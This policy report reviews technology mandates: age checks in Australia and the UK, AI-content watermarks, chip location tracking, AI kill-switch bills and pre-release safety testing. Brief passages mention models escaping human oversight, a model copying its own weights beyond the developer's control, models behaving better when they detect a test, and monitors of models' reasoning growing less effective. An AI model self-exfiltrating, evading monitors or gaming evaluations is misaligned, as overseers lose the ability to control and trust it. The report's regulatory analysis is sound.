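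Counting airbags once, that is one success in four. Of four other rules, the one for catalytic converters succeeded and those for truck antilock brakes, aircraft locator beacons and smart guns failed, which brings the total to two in eight, or 25%. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 3% to 65%, so this is no real evidence that technology-forcing rules do worse than others. Deciding which rules belong in the group also takes judgment, and moving one case in or out would change the rate noticeably.

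The result here is also better under a looser criterion. With positive train control and cellulosic fuel added to the list, workable technology eventually came into general use in six of ten cases, though several of the six took far longer than the law allowed. The four exceptions were smart guns, cellulosic fuel, coke ovens and lead smelters.

Forecasts for such rules can also be much further off. The biofuel law that set the cellulosic quota also required other renewable fuels, and fuel companies could comply by buying credits. In 2013, credit prices implied costs up to 1,400% above the EPA's estimate, although speculation probably accounted for some of the increase. Morgenstern concludes that rules like this need "a reasonable plan B", such as a limit that loosens automatically if the technology is late or costs pass a set level.

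## Age checks and labels on AI-generated content

Laws that make online services check their users' ages and laws that make companies label AI-generated content are too new for a full retrospective review, but both already have some results. Both are mainly diffusion mandates, because companies were selling age checks and marking AI images before the laws took effect. The technology therefore arrived without much trouble, but it is harder to tell how accurate it is, how many services use it and whether it protects anyone.

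### Three ways to check an age

A document check reads the date of birth on a passport or driving license and usually compares the photo with a selfie. It can be very accurate, but many teenagers have no photo ID, and people worry about where the images go. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes an incident at a contractor for the chat service Discord that may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

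Facial age estimation does not require an identity document. Software trained on faces of known ages estimates the user's age from a selfie and compares the estimate with a pass mark. Most systems then delete the image. The pass mark can be higher than the legal age, much as some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. Users whose estimated age is below the pass mark must use another method.

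Behavioral methods, which regulators call age inference, estimate age from what a person does on a service. Most users never notice them, but they can't keep a child out at the start because the software has nothing to analyze until the child has used the service for a while.

### Australia's trial of face estimation

Australia passed a law in November 2024 setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and published the full results of its trial of age-checking technology nine months later. In *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, the government described more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and said the trial had found age assurance "effective".

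The detailed results on face estimation are less reassuring. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports how often the software judged people to be 16 or over:

| True age | Tests | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

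These figures cover six providers. The testers left out two others because they performed so poorly at this age limit that including them would have skewed the results. A platform that chose its supplier carelessly could get worse results than those in the table.

Parts of the trial report contradict its own data. According to the text, the software wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%. The figures in the text are close to the table's results for people a year older. The report also states that a minimum age of 13 reliably keeps out 11- and 12-year-olds, but in its table the software accepted 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds.

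The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that nobody should expect face estimation to enforce an exact age. It recommends a buffer of two or three years, with a second check for anyone whose estimated age falls within it. Based on a rough estimate from the trial's figures, raising the pass mark from 16 to 19 would reduce the share of 15-year-olds who pass from 73% to about 34%, and the share of 13-year-olds from 38% to about 7%. This assumes that the software's estimates for each age follow a bell curve with the spread the trial reported. With the higher pass mark, however, nearly half of 16-year-olds would have to prove their age another way, and they are among the people least likely to have a document that does so.

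The Guardian examined the trial's data and concluded that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or Southeast Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial's final report, however, found no significant evidence of systematic disparities across skin tones.

### What happened in Australia

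The Australian law took effect on December 10, 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considered ten large services to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). These figures count accounts rather than children, and one child may have had several, including unused ones. The total can also include people who had never used the service.

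Surveys give a better idea of how many children the law affected. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares children's answers from around the start of the restrictions with answers from about three months later. Its main analysis followed 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. FBC News reports the figures for daily use.

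| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using social media at least daily | about 60% | about 58% |
| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

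Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but daily use hardly changed. In an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents, account ownership fell more, from 49.7% to 31.3%. That survey covered children as young as 8, which may explain part of the difference. Parents may also have missed accounts that their children kept, since a third of parents in the later survey didn't know about their child's recent use.

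Most Australian children who kept their accounts didn't need an elaborate workaround. Children could give more than one reason for still having an account. About half (50.2%) said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age. Getting help from a parent and using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were less common. Unlike drivers in 1974, who had to disable the seat-belt interlock to avoid it, many of these children never encountered the check.

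In July 2026, outside testers who had helped design Australia's age-check system opened 50 accounts across ten platforms and declared an age of 16. Nine of the platforms never asked for proof of age, according to *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026). eSafety had already found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed.

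Checking everyone's age would help, but it wouldn't be enough if platforms relied on a single face scan and let through anyone it estimated to be 16 or older. About 57% of children aged 13 to 15 would pass, based on the average of the trial's results for the three ages.

The law requires "reasonable steps" but sets no numerical performance standard, so it is hard to say which platforms have broken it. eSafety says courts must decide what is reasonable for each service. A US vehicle standard this vague would probably fail the requirement for an objective test. A numerical limit, such as a maximum share of 14-year-olds who may pass the age check, would be easier to enforce, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure that share on live services.

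In March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some cases by the middle of the year. In June, the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). In October, ten months after the law took effect, Bloomberg reported that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*).

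### What happened in the UK

The UK's main age-check duties took effect on July 25, 2025. They are meant to keep people under 18 away from pornography and other harmful material, not to keep younger teenagers off social media. Users of the 32 services that Ofcom studied completed more than 69 million checks between July and December, compared with about 3 million in the previous six months. Of these services, 91% offered face estimation, the most widely available method, followed by photo ID at 84%.

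The largest pornography sites introduced age checks, but their visitors could switch to sites without them. In August 2025, 41 of the 100 most popular sites had age checks. By the end of January, 77 did, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). By June the number had fallen to 64, partly because sites without checks had become popular enough to enter the top 100. Another ten blocked British users.

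A website abroad can ignore British law and gain visitors from the sites that obey it. Estimated traffic rose at 10 of the 17 sites without age checks that Ofcom analyzed, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Carmakers seldom face this problem, because their competitors can't legally sell cars without the required airbags. Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. Its fines so far total about £4.4 million.

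Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. About 8% visited a pornography site in a month, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left. Five children who visited pornography sites were tracked both before and after the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub, which had added age checks, fell from 122 to 8. But four of the five visited more pornography sites in the second period, and one 14-year-old went from using only Pornhub to trying 25 sites. Five children are too few to show how common this is.

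The estimated number of daily VPN users in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, but the data don't show how many were children. In a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though others probably did so without admitting it.

Social media has changed less. Ofcom found that 73% of children aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties began. In a survey that asked more generally about inappropriate content, the share who said they had been upset or scared by it fell from 29% to 24%. Many things besides age checks affect these figures, including how well platforms find harmful posts and what their recommendation systems promote.

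Four of the social media services that Ofcom studied relied first on behavioral methods. Ofcom compared the number of users these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, so those services may have missed a large proportion of their child users. The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates include people who aren't logged in, while the companies' figures generally don't.

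The UK now plans its own ban on certain social media for under-16s, and the government expects it to begin in spring 2027. The government asked for technical advice before writing the detailed rules, and Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reports that Ofcom identified face estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID as suitable methods, and that it expects 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will need to take action. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that many adults will also have to verify their age.

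### How labels on AI content work

A visible label is a statement, seen or heard, that AI made or altered something. It might be a caption on an image, a notice beside a video or a spoken warning in an audio clip. Anyone can understand it, but someone who wants to deceive people can cut it out.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as which program made an image and when. Companies can sign it cryptographically so that software can detect whether someone has altered it. However, a copy of the image may not include the metadata, and many platforms discard it when they process an upload.

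A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. An image generator can make tiny changes to the pixels, and a text generator can slightly favor certain words, in a pattern that a detector recognizes. Watermarks are more durable than metadata, but they work only if the generator adds them and whoever checks the content has the right detector. People can run openly available models that add no marks.

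### Laws in China, the EU and California

China's labeling measures, the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act combine these methods differently:

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | Add visible labels where content could mislead people, and put hidden labels in metadata | Make generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machines | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool |
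| **People or organizations that publish the content** | Declare AI content when posting it | Disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | No general duty |
| **Platforms** | Check metadata and label the content | No general duty under Article 50 | Show users the origin data they find, and keep it in the file |
| **First date set by law** | September 2025 | August 2026 | January 2026 |

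China's measures took effect on schedule on September 1, 2025. They require the most of platforms, which must distinguish between confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. Metadata can confirm that AI made a file, while a user's declaration makes it "possible". If a platform finds neither but detects signs of AI, it must label the content "suspected". Because this last category relies on detectors, even a low false-positive rate could put the label on a great many genuine posts.

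In the EU, the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act generally took effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2026 instead. On that timetable, the marking duty for older generators is only days old. The act requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", so how much editing they must survive is open to dispute.

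In 2025, California amended its law on labeling AI-generated content, postponing AI companies' duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The amendment also gave large platforms new duties from January 2027. Starting in 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users of new devices attach information about a recording's origin. Among AI generators, the law covers only those with more than a million monthly users, and its requirements to mark content don't apply to text.

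### Whether the labels appear and survive

The best-known audits predate the EU and California requirements, so they mostly show what companies did voluntarily. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks and 18% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes.

Platforms often failed to show a label even when companies had promised one. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, and only about 30% received a correct label. That October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with origin data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. This result is consistent with Indicator's larger audit, though one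 video can't establish a failure rate.

Watermarks have done better in tests of ordinary editing. Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, cropped AI-generated images to a tenth of their content and could still identify the source more than 90% of the time, with a false positive rate below one in a million. Text watermarks can also survive rewriting if the passage is long enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had people paraphrase watermarked text. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, which is much longer than many social media posts.

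In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao and colleagues tested a watermark known for its resilience. Ordinary changes, such as compression and brightness adjustments, removed it from at most 3% of images, but deliberate attacks that rebuilt the images with AI removed it from 93–99% of them. Watermarks can therefore identify AI content that people share carelessly or honestly, but they offer little protection against someone determined to pass off a fake as real.

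### How the mandates score

| Test | Australia's minimum age | UK age checks | AI-content labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On time?** | Partly: nine of ten platforms in a July 2026 test didn't ask for proof | Yes at the largest sites, but not at many smaller ones | Yes in China, with postponements in the EU and California |
| **Functioned?** | Poorly near age 16 without a buffer | Fairly well at sites with strong checks, but doubtful for behavioral methods | Watermarks survive ordinary editing, but metadata often disappears |
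| **In use?** | Partly | Widely, but users can switch sites | On a minority of content in the 2025 audits |
| **Reduced harm as predicted?** | No clear change after three months | Probably less access to some pornography, but little change on social media | Unknown |

The last test is difficult to apply because these laws have no forecast as precise as NHTSA's for airbags. eSafety says Australia's minimum age is meant to give children more time to develop digital skills and resilience. That is a reasonable aim, but it would be hard to show that the law had failed to achieve it.

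These mandates also depend on companies using the technology after they install it. Parents decided whether to use the V-chip, but companies often decide when to apply age checks and AI labels. A regulator therefore has to test live services as well as ask whether they have the technology.

### Whether partial coverage helps

Supporters reply that a safety measure doesn't have to reach everyone to be useful. Seat belts saved lives when only some people wore them. eSafety argues that even small effects can matter across a whole population. Fewer children now say most of their peers use social media, and if children feel less pressure to join, the law could help some who never had an account. An age check may also keep a child from seeing pornography by accident, even if it only delays one who is looking for it.

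In early surveys, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This is weak evidence that the law does nothing, because the surveys are too small to detect the effects that supporters expect. For example, if losing an account cuts a child's risk of some problem from 20% to 15%, and 10% of children lose their accounts, the risk across all children falls by only half a percentage point. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 100,000 children in each of two groups, and eSafety's main analysis had 803.

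Comparing children just under 16 with those who have just turned 16 would be more informative. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a sudden rise in account ownership or daily use at 16 would show the restriction has an effect. A rise in sleep problems or bullying at the same age would suggest it prevents harm. eSafety's two-year evaluation will also include smartphone tracking and administrative records, which don't depend on children admitting what they do online. Researchers should also check whether children are moving to other services, since those in the first survey reported more use of messaging and online games.

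Partial coverage is a more serious problem for AI labels because people may trust whatever has no label. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. A missing label is weak evidence that a post wasn't made by AI. If AI made 10% of the posts in a feed and the platform labeled 30% of those, about 7% of the unlabeled posts would still be AI-generated.

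To test whether labeling only some AI-generated posts helps, a platform could randomly vary the share that carry labels and measure how well people tell AI-generated posts from genuine ones. Labeling would count as helpful if people made fewer mistakes overall, including about unlabeled posts.

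## Proposals to require safety technology in AI models and chips

US lawmakers have proposed requiring three kinds of safety technology for advanced AI: chips whose location officials can check, models that their developers can shut down, and safety tests before a model's release. As of early December 2026, none of these requirements was federal law, though Congress was close to passing the one on chips. An early form of location checking is already in use, and companies can switch off models that run on their own servers. Safety tests also exist, but researchers disagree about how much a good score proves.

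### Chips that show where they are

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers still get them there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification in covered chips before export. A revised version from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which seems to leave more room for software added after the chip is made.

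Both versions covered only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted, much as the EU requires marks on AI content only as far as technically feasible. This makes the bill a diffusion mandate. If no technique were feasible on that day, the Secretary would arguably have nothing to require. The wording might also exclude a better technique invented later. According to PolicyRisk, the introduced bill separately required a one-year study of the feasibility and cost of newer mechanisms.

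The leading method of checking a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 km from Singapore, can't appear to be in Singapore unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. The method is weaker near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a two-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't show which country the chip was in. A chip that never replies might be smuggled, broken or unplugged.

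*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found this method the most robust and feasible if inspectors follow up on suspicious results in person. It concluded that the system would help catch smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its serious shortcomings had received too little attention.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This account is based on Foster's recollection, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

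Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for government audits. Nvidia can hardly call location checks infeasible while requiring customers to use them. It is fairer to object that the checks are untested, because CSET assessed methods and costs but did not run a field trial, and a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against a smuggler. Nvidia would also be checking on its own sales, which is one reason to prefer CSET's recommendation that a certified third party run the servers.

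The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the House's defense bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

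### Models that can be shut down

In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to fully shut down the largest AI models before they began training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people use them. Later state bills mostly required companies to publish their safety plans instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

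The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to do so.

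The bill gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies might have to comply up to three months before they receive any guidance. A company that fixes a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it doesn't violate the law. Otherwise it could owe up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with just enough revenue to be covered would owe a full year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

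Most of the required technology already exists for models that run on a company's own servers. The government has interrupted access to commercial models once, in June 2026, when export controls temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A company can't switch off copies of a model that it doesn't control, such as those that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering only copies under the developer's control. The federal bill tells the department to consider how companies make models available when it decides which systems to cover. But the bill's definition of lost control includes a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the system copied those weights to someone else's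 computer, the company's switch might not stop the copy. No company is known to have technology that would reliably stop a model in that situation, so a rule that required it would be technology-forcing.

The bill also doesn't set a maximum time for a shutdown or require regular drills. It provides for an audit after the company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until an emergency.

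Supporters want the power to shut down AI models in place before an emergency. Moran says stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. But Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. A mistaken order could stop a service that hospitals or banks depend on, and under the bill an appeal wouldn't pause the order. The department would, however, have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

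Congress has not passed the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

### Tests before release

Three other federal proposals concern testing. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in who does the testing and what a model must achieve:

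| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in early December 2026** | Senate bill | House discussion draft | Revised House bill |
| **Who tests** | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations |
| **What a model needs** | Approval before release | To meet government safety standards | Evaluation, but no binding federal standard |

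Some of what these proposals would require already happens without a law. Companies have agreed to share models with government agencies before release, and a White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The proposals differ in how they handle the risk that safety technology won't be ready in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would bar the release of a model without approval. If good tests weren't available, officials would have to delay releases or approve models on weak evidence. Companies would press for approval, as carmakers pressed for more time when they had no working device.

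Qualified staff may be in short supply as well as tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates models, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The paper also questions building a private testing industry from scratch, because with only about five leading companies, the government might do the work faster and more independently.

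Advocates of mandatory tests say that voluntary tests cover only what companies allow. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged the Senate to require independent evaluations and binding government standards. They cited recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that an "aggressive auditing regime" in a bipartisan House bill could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

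None of the three proposals would override stronger state rules. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### What a test score can prove

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no current test can show that a model will be safe in use. It compares AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60, because engineers understand how speed and structure affect the result. Nobody has a similar theory of AI models, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't guarantee good behavior on slightly different ones.

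To show this, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark that a safe model should refuse. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but not the meaning, and gave them to 11 models. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between the best and worst wordings, and for one by 20%.

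Typically, about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the one in 20 or so expected by chance, so the effect is real, at least for these models. The gap between the best and worst of 20 results exaggerates the typical difference, however. All 11 models were also fairly small, and the experiment doesn't show how much wording affects the most advanced systems.

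Crash tests are also less reliable than the comparison suggests. Airbags that passed them killed children in slower crashes, and prevented far fewer deaths than NHTSA had predicted from its early tests. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsafe at any AUC* how Boeing argued that a system's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently and contributed to fatal crashes. Engineers understood the physics in all these cases, but they learned from studying accidents what their tests had missed.

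The best reply to *Beyond Benchmarks* is that AI tests can be useful as one source of evidence that regulators check against results. Kroll and colleagues say tests of a model are necessary but can't establish safety on their own, because accidents also depend on the people and organizations using it. But they conclude that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that developers can learn from other dangerous industries.

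Testers can also estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use without understanding how it works. If they draw *n* requests at random from real use and the model handles all of them safely, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With three million requests, that limit is about one failure in a million. Running that many tests is practical for software but not for cars, because each crash test destroys a car.

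At a failure rate of one in a million, a model that receives a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, which isn't true of requests from an attacker looking for a weakness, and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A model that gives dangerous instructions during a test is capable of giving them, whatever its average score. In the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, for example, testing 20 wordings exposed failures that one wording would have missed. Tests are therefore better suited to blocking a model than to certifying that it is safe.

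Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses of AI instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require a human expert and audits of real results, while low-risk uses would carry warnings. These audits are a good idea with or without pre-release tests. But the plan does little about a general-purpose model that breaks into computers before anyone has assigned it a use. It could also put most of the duty on the companies that adapt models. In the model of weak AI safety rules described earlier, a low standard for only those companies can lead developers to do less about safety.

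### Rules that outlast the technology

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A law could require companies to monitor models by having a second program check the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. If later models wrote out less of their reasoning, companies could obey the law while the monitor caught fewer problems.

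One precedent from car regulation is the brief seat-belt reminder that replaced the interlock. It hardly affected belt use, but the standard requiring it stayed in force for about half a century.

One argument for naming the method anyway is that companies required to keep their models' reasoning readable would have a reason not to build models that hide it. A more flexible rule would require a company to show, for each new model, that its monitoring catches a set share of deliberately planted misbehavior. Companies could then change methods as long as the results didn't decline. However, the planted cases would have to resemble real misbehavior, and regulators can't be sure that they do.

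Federal agencies generally take much longer to write a rule than AI companies take to release a new model. Congress ordered the automatic emergency braking standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it 30 months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, or about one model every two months. At that pace, the company would release 15 models in 30 months and nine during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. Many releases are small improvements, so these numbers overstate how quickly a rule would become outdated. Still, a rule that refers to a particular model's weaknesses might be outdated within a year.

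Congress can draft a bill quickly but takes longer to pass one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the core of the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. The Chip Security Act took about 19 months to get from introduction to the final defense bill. If it passes in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, the requirement would take effect about two and a half years after lawmakers first proposed it.

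### Ways to write the law

A performance standard works best when officials can measure the result. A shutdown rule could give a company ten minutes to stop a model on all its servers, and officials could test this with unannounced drills. For chips, officials could secretly move a few to another country and check whether the system detected the move. Supporters of binding standards want the government to set such limits because they don't trust companies to choose their own. Opponents can point out that there is no equally good measure of "safe enough to release", and that companies may train models to do well on the test specified in the law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favors independent verifiers, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Capitol Releases). He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But verifiers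 might be lenient to win companies' business, unless the government checks their work.

Staged deadlines let companies and regulators start with what already works, as carmakers did when they introduced catalytic converters in California first. CSET recommends this approach for chips, with companies choosing their own method and the results being tested before deciding whether to require a particular one. The SAFE AI Act is also staged, and its sponsors say it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). People worried about the near future object that the most dangerous models may arrive during the delay. Hashim calls 18 months "a very, very long wait". Companies may also object, because they would have to invest before knowing what the later stages require.

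In a readiness review, an independent body would check whether a technology works before companies are required to use it. This would make companies less likely to have to install unreliable equipment, as truck manufacturers did with antilock brakes in 1975. The danger for supporters of a mandate is that companies will try to look unready. The dispute over chip tracking shows why the reviewer would need the power to demand test results and internal documents, since the industry's public position may differ from what its engineers think.

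The law would also have to settle what happens if the review is late. Under the drunk-driver detection mandate, carmakers have no duty until NHTSA acts, so every delay postpones the requirement. Congress could reverse this for AI by having the duty begin on a fixed date unless the reviewer publishes evidence that the technology failed specified tests. An agency then couldn't delay the requirement by doing nothing, but companies would have to comply even if an understaffed reviewer hadn't finished its review.
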